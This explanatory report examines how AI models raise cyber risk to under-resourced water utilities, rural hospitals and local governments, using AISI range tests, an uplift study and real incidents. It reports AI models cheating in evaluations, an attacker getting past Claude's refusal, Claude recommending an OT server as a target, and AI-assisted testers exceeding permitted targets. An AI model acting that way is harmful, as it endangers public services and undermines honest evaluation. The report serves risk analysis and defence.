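# AI-enabled cyberattacks and under-resourced critical infrastructure

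## Which essential services lack security staff, and why?

Small water utilities, rural hospitals and town governments provide essential services, and many have no dedicated computer security staff. AI is making it cheaper and easier to break into computer networks. How much does that change the threat to such organisations, when many were already easy to break into?

Critical infrastructure means services whose failure endangers life or the economy, such as water, power, health care and emergency response. These services rely on two kinds of computing. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing and records. Operational technology (OT) is the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. At a waterworks, OT tracks tank levels, turns pumps on and off, adds chemicals and adjusts pressure, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Hinchman,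 2026), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress. The switching device is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs a pump, valve or other machine.

OT used to be separate from the office network and the internet. Utilities have been connecting it to them because wells, tanks and pumping stations can be miles apart, and remote access lets one operator manage them all without driving to each. Some of this equipment is now internet-exposed, meaning anyone on the public internet can reach it without passing through a protected network.

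An intrusion generally has three stages. The attacker enters some part of the network, moves through it to the target systems, and then acts on them, for example by copying data, locking it or interfering with a machine. If a controller is reachable from the internet, the attacker can skip the second stage.

Ransomware attackers lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. They have hit water and wastewater systems in California, New Jersey and Nevada. Hinchman testified that these attacks disrupted computers and forced staff to run some systems by hand for a time. Other attackers do not seek money. In November 2023, a group linked to Iran broke into a Pennsylvania water system, and workers had to halt pumping at one station. Far more utilities had similar problems in July 2026, when attackers targeted exposed controllers in at least a dozen states.

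Uplift is how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it. If an attacker uses AI in a break-in that would have succeeded anyway, the uplift is close to zero, however bad the damage. For example, a novice needs little help to break into a controller that is exposed to the internet and still has its factory password. AI can also provide uplift by increasing the number of attacks, if it lets the same person work through a hundred small targets in the time that one used to take.

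### How many organisations are there?

EPA data support the usual figure of about 50,000 US community water systems, which are systems that serve at least 25 residents, or 15 connections, all year round. *Compliance Evaluation of Community Water Systems in the United States* (2024), by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), reports 49,738 for 2021. The Environmental Data & Governance Initiative's *Threats to Drinking Water Call for Stronger Regulation and Enforcement*, which uses EPA data, reports 49,138 for July 2025. Much larger figures cover all public water systems, a wider class that includes campgrounds, petrol stations and schools with their own wells. EPA's own figures for that class differ, with over 148,000 in *Information about Public Water Systems* and 156,000 in *Learn about Capacity Development*. Hinchman's total of nearly 170,000 also includes some 16,500 wastewater systems.

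The other common figure needs correcting. In an October op-ed, CyberScoop's *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), three security policy writers put the number of systems serving 3,300 people or fewer at some 45,000. EPA's inventory does not bear this out. Humphreys (2022), in *Small Water Systems*, a report for Congress's research service, broke the inventory down by size:

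| People served | Systems | Running total | Running share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 500 | 26,682 | 26,682 | 54% |
| 501 to 3,300 | 13,308 | 39,990 | 81% |
| 3,301 to 10,000 | 4,992 | 44,982 | 91% |
| More than 10,000 | 4,461 | 49,443 | 100% |

There are 45,000 drinking water systems that serve 10,000 people or fewer, and about 40,000 of them serve 3,300 or fewer. *Water Utilities Seek Resources To Combat Growing Cyberattack Threat* (Water Online, 2026) explains that federal law requires systems serving more than 3,300 people to assess their risks and plan for emergencies. That requirement covers the 5,000 systems serving between 3,301 and 10,000 people, which the op-ed's count would wrongly exclude.

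Most of these water utilities are very small. Private owners hold about 54% of the 40,000, and Humphreys notes that such a system is generally a sideline of another business, such as a mobile home park, or part of a homeowners' association. By comparison, the whole US electricity sector had 2,938 utilities in 2019. But the number of water systems is a poor guide to the number of people at risk, because the 91% of community systems that serve 10,000 people or fewer supply only about 17% of the population on community water.

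Large water utilities tend to have help with security. AMWA (2026), the association of metropolitan water agencies, told Congress that a large utility, Fairfax Water, employs dedicated cybersecurity staff. NAWC, another trade association, says more than 90% of its private member companies have comprehensive cybersecurity plans. Some utilities have much less support, however. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support* reports on a pilot of free security training in which 113 utilities of all sizes expressed interest, 72 began the course and 43 finished it. In the feedback survey, some respondents described themselves as "the only employee", and others left all their IT to an outside vendor. Asked what might stop them from acting on the training, 26 respondents named a lack of security personnel, 24 a lack of funding and 13 a lack of guidance. These utilities volunteered,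 so those that did not may well be worse off.

The figures for hospitals and local governments are older and rougher. *Buying down risk* (Herr, Morgus and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate by the health care company Kaiser Permanente that in 2017 up to 75% of the health care industry could not reach an adequate standard of security. It also cites a 2019 British survey in which 36% of small and medium-sized firms said the same of themselves. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the British firms were judging themselves and were not hospitals. Both figures also predate the current generation of AI. Still, the British survey suggests that the problem is not limited to the United States or to public bodies.

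The evidence on local government is mostly about hiring. Aspen Digital, a programme of the Aspen Institute think tank, reports that 59% of cybersecurity teams across all sectors are understaffed, and that in rural areas security posts take 70% longer to fill than other IT jobs. Its essay describes rural schools where the technology coordinator also teaches physical education and coaches basketball. State governments can lack security staff too. Wendy Nather, who ran security for the Texas Education Agency before becoming an industry analyst, told O'Donnell-Welch in *Q&A* that she started a state government job with "a literal budget of zero, and no people".

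### Where the 80% figure comes from

A common claim about water security is that about 80% of US water systems lack basic cyber hygiene, meaning routine precautions such as changing default passwords and keeping software up to date. The CyberScoop op-ed repeats the claim and links to a press release from the Office of Sen. Catherine Cortez Masto, *Cortez Masto Leads Two Bipartisan Bills to Support Disaster Preparedness and Cybersecurity*. The release says that only 20% of water and wastewater systems have "even basic levels of cyber protection", but it cites no source.

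The same sentence had already appeared, almost word for word, in the Office of Sen. Mike Rounds' *Rounds, Cortez Masto Introduce Bills to Enhance Cyber Resources*. The earliest version found so far is from June 2023, in the Office of Rep. Zach Nunn's *Representative Zach Nunn Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Fortify Rural Water Systems* (2023), which also gives no study, sample or definition of "basic". When Nunn talked to Raccoon Valley Radio about the bill, the 20% became a share of "publicly owned" systems, which excludes nearly half of all community systems. SecurityInfoWatch's *Bipartisan bills aim to boost cybersecurity, disaster preparedness for rural water systems* (2025) credited the number to an EPA initiative on water cybersecurity but named no document.

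The closest figure EPA has published, in material for utilities produced with the FBI, is that less than 25% of the operators surveyed carry out a cybersecurity risk assessment every year. That matches a result from an industry survey, the Water Sector Coordinating Council's *Water and Wastewater Systems Cybersecurity 2021 State of the Sector* (2021). Somebody may have rounded "less than 25%" down to 20% and turned a question about yearly assessments into one about protection in general, but nothing on the record proves it.

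The survey is useful but limited. According to Route Fifty's *Survey shows many water utilities struggle with cybersecurity* (2021), 606 utilities took part, or about 1% of the country's water and wastewater systems. Krebs on Security (2021) reported that only 37.9% had identified all the IT equipment on their networks, with a further 21.7% working on it. This is closer to "basic hygiene" than a yearly risk assessment is, because a utility cannot protect a computer it does not know it has. OpenGov Asia reported that about 64% had no chief information security officer. It also reported that 7.6% assessed their risks quarterly and 5% weekly, in addition to the "less than 25%" that did so yearly. If respondents could choose only one answer, more than a quarter assessed their risks at least once a year. WaterISAC's *Water and Wastewater System Cybersecurity Anonymous Survey*, open to every US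 utility, is meant to update these numbers.

Other measurements give quite different shares because they count different failings. In 2024, EPA's inspector general had more than 1,000 systems, each serving at least 50,000 people, examined from outside. Of these, 97, or under a tenth, had critical or high-risk weaknesses and another 211 had lesser ones, according to ASIS International's summary. EPA has also said that over 70% of the systems it inspected from September 2023 were violating the law on risk assessment. The details quoted by Water Online concern documents with required sections missing, and a utility with such documents may still have good passwords. AWWA's *Cybersecurity a top priority for utilities, report finds* reports a water industry survey in which a quarter of small systems said they had limited ability to put security controls in place.

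The evidence supports the claim that many utilities skip basic precautions, but the share among the smallest is unknown. Nobody who repeats the 80% figure has shown what was counted. It could still be right, or even too low for systems serving 500 people, which the inspector general's scan left out and a voluntary survey is likely to miss.

### Why the shortage persists

Small organisations lack security staff in large part because security has a high fixed cost and they have few people to spread it over. If one specialist costs $120,000 a year, that comes to 12 cents per person for a utility serving a million people and $120 per person for a town of 1,000. The gap is smaller for security tools, which Aspen Digital says cost three to five times as much per person in small communities.

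A town could in principle raise its water rates to pay for security staff. In Axios' *Cyberattacks expose U.S. water vulnerabilities*, Kevin Morley of the American Water Works Association says that municipalities set those rates and that increases are politically difficult. Voters who notice a higher bill will not notice an attack that failed. Local governments or special districts own most of the larger utilities, so spending on water also competes with schools, roads and police.

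Within a water utility, cybersecurity competes for money with the work of supplying clean water. Clean water rules come first, and small systems already struggle to meet them. According to EPA, small systems broke health-based drinking water rules at 1.7 times the rate of large systems in 2021. Much of the infrastructure is also more than 50 years old. A manager with money for one project has a pump that is failing now and a regulator asking about contaminants. Managers face less pressure to spend on cybersecurity because, as EPA told the GAO, no requirement to assess cyber risk covers wastewater systems or the smallest drinking water systems.

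Hospitals also struggle to pay for security. Nather, in an account by TechSmart, gives the example of a shop with a small profit margin, which cannot realistically spend as much on security as a larger company. A rural hospital that barely breaks even is in the same position, and security competes with patient care for its money. Security measures can also get in the way of treatment. Nather told O'Donnell-Welch that hospital staff will remove access controls from a system if that is what it takes to save a life. A security officer who insisted on an extra login step for every piece of medical equipment, and refused to remove it, would not last long in the job.

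The equipment is also a problem. Morley told Axios that engineers originally designed many of today's digital controls for efficiency and reliability, without considering attackers. Industrial machines last for decades, and their software stays unchanged. Villadiego's *How AI protects critical infrastructure from emerging global threats* reports that much of this equipment still runs on versions of Windows from the 1990s and early 2000s, and that many devices cannot run ordinary security software. Villadiego heads a company that sells network monitoring, so readers may discount the conclusion that network monitoring is the only answer, but the description of the machines agrees with the GAO's.

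Replacing equipment is a capital project, and even updating it is difficult. An office can restart its laptops overnight, but a water treatment plant supplies a town at all hours, and a faulty update may stop a pump. Herr and colleagues argue that in local government, good stewardship of taxpayers' money has traditionally meant using equipment until it breaks. The constant updates and early replacement that security specialists advise can look like waste to a town treasurer.

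The last constraint, and perhaps the most stubborn, is a shortage of people. Larger firms hire away the best security staff. Few specialists will move to a small town for a lower salary, so rural employers have to train existing staff or share a specialist with a neighbour. Water utilities also lack ordinary operators. In 2020 EPA projected that a third of the sector's workers would be eligible to retire within ten years, a figure Humphreys cites among the problems of small systems. When the only person who understands the plant leaves, the town's first concern is to find another operator.

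### The cyber poverty line

Wendy Nather coined the term "cyber poverty line", or "security poverty line", for the level of money, staff and skill below which an organisation cannot protect itself adequately. Herr and colleagues date the term to 2011, while Aspen Digital dates it to 2013.

Nather lists four things that an organisation can lack: money, expertise, capability and influence. Expertise means people who know what to do with the money. Capability is the organisation's power to change its own systems despite the constraints on them. A utility whose controller cannot accept an update lacks it, however much money the utility has. Influence is the power to make suppliers meet its demands. A big city can tell a software company to fix a flaw or lose the contract, but a village with one licence has to take the product as it comes. A grant provides money but may do little about the other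 three shortages, and an organisation without expertise can easily spend it on the wrong thing.

Large organisations can therefore fall below the line as well. Herr and colleagues mention a 2019 Senate report that found eight federal agencies seriously underinvesting in security. The concept's weakness is that nobody has set the line at a particular budget or headcount. Aspen Digital calls it a measurable threshold, but the British firms in the 2019 survey only said which side they thought they were on.

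Sources also disagree about why organisations remain poorly protected. Aspen Digital argues that rural communities understand the danger but cannot afford protection. Herr and colleagues include attitudes to security among the causes, along with badly designed technology and poor market incentives. The training pilot mostly supports Aspen Digital's view. The utilities that took part wanted to improve, more than 90% of those surveyed felt that they understood the basics better afterwards, and they said they lacked staff and money. Yet the Cyber Readiness Institute found most of its participants through water industry associations. When it telephoned more than 1,000 utilities directly, only a handful started the course. The pilot cannot show whether the rest were indifferent or too busy.

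Embarrassment makes it harder to find out which organisations lack security staff. Nather told O'Donnell-Welch that these organisations don't describe their situation at conferences, but that after a talk on the subject, people come up and say, "yeah, that's us, don't tell anyone."

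## What can AI models do against weakly defended networks in tests?

Testing an AI model's attacks on a working water utility would be irresponsible, so the best public evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks and defence. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built two. It tests AI agents, which are AI models that use software tools to carry out many steps towards a goal. AISI puts an agent on the simulated network, gives it an objective, and counts the steps it completes without human help.

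"The Last Ones" is a test that imitates an office network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes about 20 machines spread over four subnets (separate sections of the network) and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The agent starts with no login details and has to reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

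"Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial site. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, which is a form of OT. The agent must get through some IT systems before it reaches the OT. Models finished the 32-step range before this one, so the number of steps is a misleading guide to difficulty.

### Results on the two ranges

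In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected organisations. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the office range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish Cooling Tower, but AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking OT, because it got stuck in the IT part of the range.

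The Decoder then reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the office range in 2 of 10 attempts and, like Mythos Preview, struggled with the IT steps of the industrial range. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the office range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10. The same post put GPT-5.5 at 3 of 10 on the office range, one more than The Decoder had reported.

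| Model | Office range finished | Industrial range finished |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | not reported |

The last row comes from a joint test of Kimi K3 by AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it outside its developer's control. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four closed models had finished the office range by then, and that the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. AISI had earlier estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed ones.

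Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, a gap as wide as 3 versus 6 successes would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The average number of steps is a more reliable measure, and it also rose, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for the first Mythos Preview and 28.5 for the most capable US models in the joint test. The industrial result is hard to attribute to chance because no model had finished that range before.

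These scores may also understate what the models can do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes), which cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit, and AISI expects it would improve further with more tokens.

Most public results for later models come from other tests. The security company Irregular runs models through its own long, multi-stage attack scenarios. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts, up from 27% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) classed Astra as the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many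 well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

Anthropic now has newer models than Mythos Preview. It found that Claude Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5's cybersecurity performance across its internal tests. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes that model, which is available to vetted organisations, as the company's most capable for security research. The best models can therefore now perform at least as well as the spring results on AISI's ranges show.

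### What the ranges leave out

AISI's ranges have no active defenders and little of the security software that a well-run company would install. The tests also don't penalize a model for setting off alarms, so it can continue after a mistake that might get an intruder removed from a network with a security team. For these reasons, AISI said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

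The ranges' designers also build a complete attack path into each network, as UK AISI and CAISI point out, so a successful attack is always possible. A real network may have no such path, or several. Real networks are also messier, with staff logging in and out, unrecorded machines and software that only partly works.

There is some evidence that this untidiness hinders AI. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, which is breaking into a network with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Of the 159 who used AI for it, about 40% named poor handling of complex environments as one of their most frequent problems, and 37% named the AI misunderstanding the environment or where to attack. Each person could pick only two problems, so the shares who had experienced these are probably higher.

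In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that takes a shortcut the designers didn't intend can pass a test without having the skill the test is meant to measure. The shortcut would help an attacker only if the real network had the same one.

Tests with active defences would be more informative, but few exist. AISI said in April and again in May that it was developing ranges with active defences, but none of the post titles on its blog up to late October 2026 announces results from one. In July, AISI ran several models against a copy of its own research platform with the same detection systems as the live version, and it reports that every model found flaws worth fixing. However, the models were searching for weaknesses, which is easier than carrying out a whole attack unnoticed.

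Irregular's results give some indication of how models might perform on defended ranges. Irregular scores models separately on evasion, the skill of avoiding detection. Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%, even though Astra did twice as well on the long scenarios. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. If that pattern holds, the latest gains help attackers most on networks that nobody is monitoring. But the pattern rests on a small set of tasks, and OpenAI's own experts saw Astra do better against software that is hard to attack. Working without guidance, it found previously unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack on the official release after about 41 hours, though nobody was monitoring the browser in that test.

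### Why "small, weakly defended" fits, and what it excludes

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could, on its own, attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to the network. The test had no defenders, which is unrealistic for a bank but close to accurate for a water utility like the one where a respondent to the Cyber Readiness Institute's survey was "the only employee". An alarm at such a utility stops an intruder only if somebody reads it and knows what to do. The test network's 20 machines are also a plausible number for a town hall or a small clinic.

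Test ranges differ in some ways from the networks of small organisations. Some small organisations pay an outside company to monitor their computers, and others have ordinary security software that would block some of what a range permits. A small office may also have fewer internal barriers than the four subnets of The Last Ones, which would make it easier to attack than the range. It is unclear which of these differences matters more, and nobody appears to have published results from a range modelled on an actual small utility or rural hospital.

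AISI's condition about network access is a bigger limitation. Both ranges start with the attacker already inside the network, so their success rates are not the odds that a real attack would succeed. If attackers got into one in twenty of the networks they tried, a 60% success rate inside would mean that 3% of all attempts succeeded. One in twenty is only an illustration, and the real share may be much higher for organisations that do not change default passwords.

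The ranges are also a poor guide to attacks on internet-exposed controllers, which don't require moving through an office network. The office range is most relevant to attacks like ransomware in a hospital or city hall, where the intruder has to get from one ordinary computer to the systems that matter.

### When people and AI work together

Yu and colleagues also ran an experiment that started outside the network and came closer than the ranges to measuring uplift. They matched 40 people into 20 pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience and secondarily by experience with AI. They randomly assigned one member of each pair to use an AI assistant and the other to work without one. Each participant had eight hours to test an identical copy of the network, with the same list of permitted targets. Only the outer zone was reachable from outside, and the internal networks lay behind it.

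The researchers checked each reported weakness against the evidence and had experts score it by severity, from 1 point for harmless information to 8 for complete control of a machine or its main function. They also ran the AI alone on the same network, with the same time and limits.

| | With AI (20 people) | Without AI (20 people) | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of weaknesses found | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
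| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 people | 3 people | no |
| Went beyond the permitted targets | 15 people | 2 people | yes |

In 18 of the 20 pairs, the person with AI had both more findings and a higher score. People with AI averaged 9.4 findings in the two most serious categories, compared with 4.1 for those without. But the highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, and the unaided group found 11 serious weaknesses that nobody with AI found.

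All participants, with or without AI, got into the outer zone. The groups differed most at the next step, where 65% of those with AI reached the internal network, compared with 15% of those without it. This is the study's most worrying result for a small organisation, because an intruder who reaches the records or control systems usually does more damage than one who gets no further than a public web server.

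Working alone, the AI scored higher and had more findings than the average person in both groups. It found a great deal in the outer zone but never got into the internal network. The people working with it stepped in 1,131 times. Nearly a third of these interventions, the largest share, came after an initial break-in, when they were trying to extend the attack. Yu and colleagues conclude that people and AI together could make progress that was hard for either alone.

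Differences between the tests may explain why this result seems to conflict with AISI's finding that models can cross a whole network unaided. Yu and colleagues used a different model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and an earlier DeepSeek model had fallen well short of the leading models on AISI's office range. The networks and starting points also differed. A single unaided run is weak evidence about what AI cannot do, and a stronger model might have got inside by itself.

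People with AI also strayed outside the permitted targets far more often. They did so 505 times, compared with 8 times for people without AI. Four participants accounted for 87% of the 505, but the problem remained common even without them. AI working alone did so 73 times. Criminals have no permitted targets, but an intruder using AI who wants only a utility's billing records could disturb equipment they never planned to touch.

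The study compared people of similar experience with and without AI, but did not test whether AI lets a complete novice do the work of a professional.

### How fast the models are improving

AISI measures progress with a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. It takes a set of narrow security tasks, notes how long each would take a human expert, and calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes.

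In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models, meaning the length of task they can complete, was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. The time horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and almost sixfold at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend or a one-off jump.

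AISI acknowledges several weaknesses in its estimate. It timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the set is now too easy to show where the best models start to fail. AISI also limited each model to 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps the results comparable but understates what models can do with more.

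A doubling time of months is well supported, though the exact rate is uncertain. When AISI left out any single model from before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work in general, imply 4.2 months. Models also improved quickly on AISI's harder single tasks. No model could complete an expert-level one before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

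This growth may matter less than it sounds for the weakest organisations, which were easy to break into before AI. It probably puts more at risk for organisations a step above them, which have taken the basic precautions and have relied, perhaps without realising it, on skilled intruders not finding them worth their time. These organisations also change slowly. A utility that replaces its controllers every twenty years would see dozens of doublings between purchases if the trend somehow lasted that long.

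*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published in June by the research group Epoch AI, separates finding a flaw in software from exploiting one, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. It found clear improvement in exploiting flaws. Across about fifteen security benchmarks combined, Mythos Preview was roughly 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. According to Epoch AI, some sceptics had called the two models equal largely because of tests of an early version of Mythos Preview and benchmarks so easy that both models scored near the top.

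The evidence on how well Anthropic's Mythos Preview finds flaws was mixed. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws publicly recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, just after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for using it, and a search on that scale with older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it was better than the AI tools the maintainers had used before. Epoch AI thinks the model's real advantage in this area is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

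Of the two skills, exploiting known flaws is the bigger threat to small utilities and hospitals. A software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it, but in a plant whose equipment cannot accept updates, the flaw may stay open for years. It is less certain that the gain carries over to such equipment, because the benchmarks that Epoch AI combined mostly cover browsers, operating systems and web applications, and barely cover the machines that run pumps and valves.

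## How has AI been used in real attacks on public services?

Attackers have used commercial AI models against a water utility, health care organisations, emergency services and government agencies. Only a few of these cases have enough public detail to show what the AI did and what the attacker did. The most detailed account is of an attack on a water utility in Mexico, in which an AI model identified the link to the industrial equipment without being asked to look for one.

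### The water utility in Monterrey

In late February 2026, the security company Gambit Security recovered a large collection of files from an attacker who had spent the winter breaking into Mexican government organisations. Some of the files concerned metropolitan Monterrey's water and drainage utility, and Gambit asked Dragos, which specialises in protecting OT, to help study them. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 files, most of them attack programs written by AI.

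The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. Claude planned the intrusion, wrote the programs and revised them when they failed. The attacker used OpenAI's GPT models to go through the collected information and turn it into structured reports in Spanish.

The attacker told Claude to gather information from across the internal network. Claude found a server that passed data between the industrial equipment and the office and could also monitor and control the equipment. The attacker had not asked about industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, which summarises Dragos' full report. Claude identified the server's purpose, rated it as valuable because of its importance to critical infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

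Claude then directed two rounds of login attempts, all of which failed, and the attacker went back to stealing data from other systems. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached any control system or even saw the plant's operations.

Claude acted unprompted only in the narrow sense that nobody told it which server mattered. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concludes that the human operator directed every stage of the wider Mexican campaign. Claude refused to help at first, and the operator took about 40 minutes to get from that refusal to a live attack.

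Dragos considers that step important because the attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of OT. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* argues that far more attackers know IT than OT, and that AI can now steer those who know IT towards industrial equipment. If so, a water utility would face more potential attackers even if none of them became more skilled. The argument is plausible, but it rests on one intrusion, in which the attacker gained nothing from the AI's suggestion. A person who found the same server could also have looked up what it did, though some might not have bothered.

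Claude used publicly known methods, and Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new capability against industrial equipment. But Claude saved the attacker time and reduced the skill needed. By Dragos' estimate, Claude did in hours what would normally take days or weeks, and it identified the industrial link within hours of getting access to the office network. Nobody timed the same intrusion without AI, so these comparisons depend on Dragos' experience of other attacks.

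Dragos, which sells monitoring for industrial networks, mainly advises utilities to use such monitoring because it says prevention alone will become less effective. But prevention worked in Monterrey, where the AI could not get past a login page, which kept the attacker away from the plant. The same attack might have succeeded against a utility that still used a factory password.

Monterrey's utility is also large, serving a metropolitan area of more than five million people, over a thousand times as many as any US system in the smallest size classes. A big office network takes a long time to explore by hand, so AI saves an attacker a lot of work there. It saves much less in a village utility with a handful of computers. But the village utility may have a weaker login, and it probably has nobody to notice repeated attempts to get past it.

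The size of the wider campaign is less certain than what happened at the utility. Gambit counted nine government agencies among the victims, while Dragos counted 11 government organisations plus the utility. Check Point, another security company, attributes the campaign to a single operator, but Live Science describes a small group. Live Science quotes a figure of 195 million stolen identities and tax records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure must include duplicates, companies or people who have died.

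Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico* reports that some of the supposed victims, the federal tax authority, the national electoral institute and the state of Jalisco, deny that anyone broke in. Jalisco's officials did acknowledge an intrusion but said it affected only federal systems. Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems* reports that Anthropic confirmed it had investigated and banned the accounts involved, so the use of Claude is better established than the amount stolen.

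### An attacker who gave up on defended networks

Another attacker used AI in a different way that same winter. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking attacker who was probably one person or a small group looking for money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker broke into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that control traffic between a network and the internet, in more than 55 countries.

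Amazon found no sign that the attacker used any flaw in the firewalls' software. The owners had left the devices' management pages exposed to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login check. Amazon rated the attacker's skill as low to medium. The attacker made up for this by using at least two commercial AI services, which provided attack plans, programs and advice on what to do next inside a particular victim's network.

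In several organisations the attacker then copied the complete database of staff passwords and targeted the backups. Criminals often do this before a ransomware attack, because a victim with no backups is more likely to pay. Amazon does not report that any ransomware attack followed.

The attacker had little success with anything harder. In their notes, they recorded repeated failures on machines whose owners had installed the latest updates or closed off unnecessary connections. The AI's instructions were technically accurate, but the attacker could not adapt them when a network differed from the plan. Amazon confirms that when the attacker met stronger defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets rather than persisting".

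This supports the idea that basic precautions still work against attackers who depend on AI. It also suggests that such attackers end up breaching organisations without them. But Amazon describes the targeting as opportunistic and names no victims, so its report does not show how many, if any, were hospitals, utilities or local governments.

AI's contribution to the number of break-ins is hard to judge. Amazon believes that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That may be true of the work inside the victims' networks, but it is less clearly true of the first step, because criminals were using ordinary software to try weak passwords on thousands of devices long before these AI models existed. Some organisations also owned several of the 600 devices, so the number of organisations affected was below 600.

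CSIS, citing the security company CrowdStrike, expects attackers with moderate skill and funding to gain most from AI. They know enough to check a model's output but lack the staff to work at a large scale. Less skilled attackers often cannot tell when a model has made a mistake. The attacker Amazon described fits that pattern fairly well, since AI helped it reach many more targets but did very little to make its attacks more sophisticated.

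### Extortion of health and emergency services

The clearest case of harm to public services was reported in August 2025, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal organisations' data and demand money for keeping it private. The criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Japan Times (2025) reported that the attacks affected them within about a month.

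The criminal threatened to publish stolen material, including health care data and financial records, rather than lock the victims' computers as ransomware attackers traditionally do. The Japan Times put the demands at $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, while Anthropic wrote that some exceeded $500,000. Neither account gives the number of victims who paid or indicates whether any ambulance service or clinic had to interrupt its work.

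According to Anthropic, Claude helped a criminal find targets, collect passwords and break into networks. The criminal also let it make decisions that a gang's senior members would normally make. Claude chose which data to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote threats to suit each victim. Anthropic believes that attacks like these would otherwise have needed a team.

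Anthropic had good evidence of what Claude did because the criminal was using its service. Its report was also meant to show how it detects and stops misuse of its own product. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a new screening tool and shared technical details with the authorities. It did not name the victims, so outsiders cannot check how large they were or how well they had protected themselves.

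The same report describes another criminal, who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to others for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic concluded that this person could not have built the core parts without AI. It makes no claim that strong about AI's contribution in the extortion case, where it calls the criminal "sophisticated". But Anthropic's summary describes only the sale of the ransomware and doesn't link it to an attack on any particular victim. CSIS says AI-written ransomware is often faulty, and gives two examples with similar errors in the part that locks the data.

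### The August 2026 warning about industrial controllers

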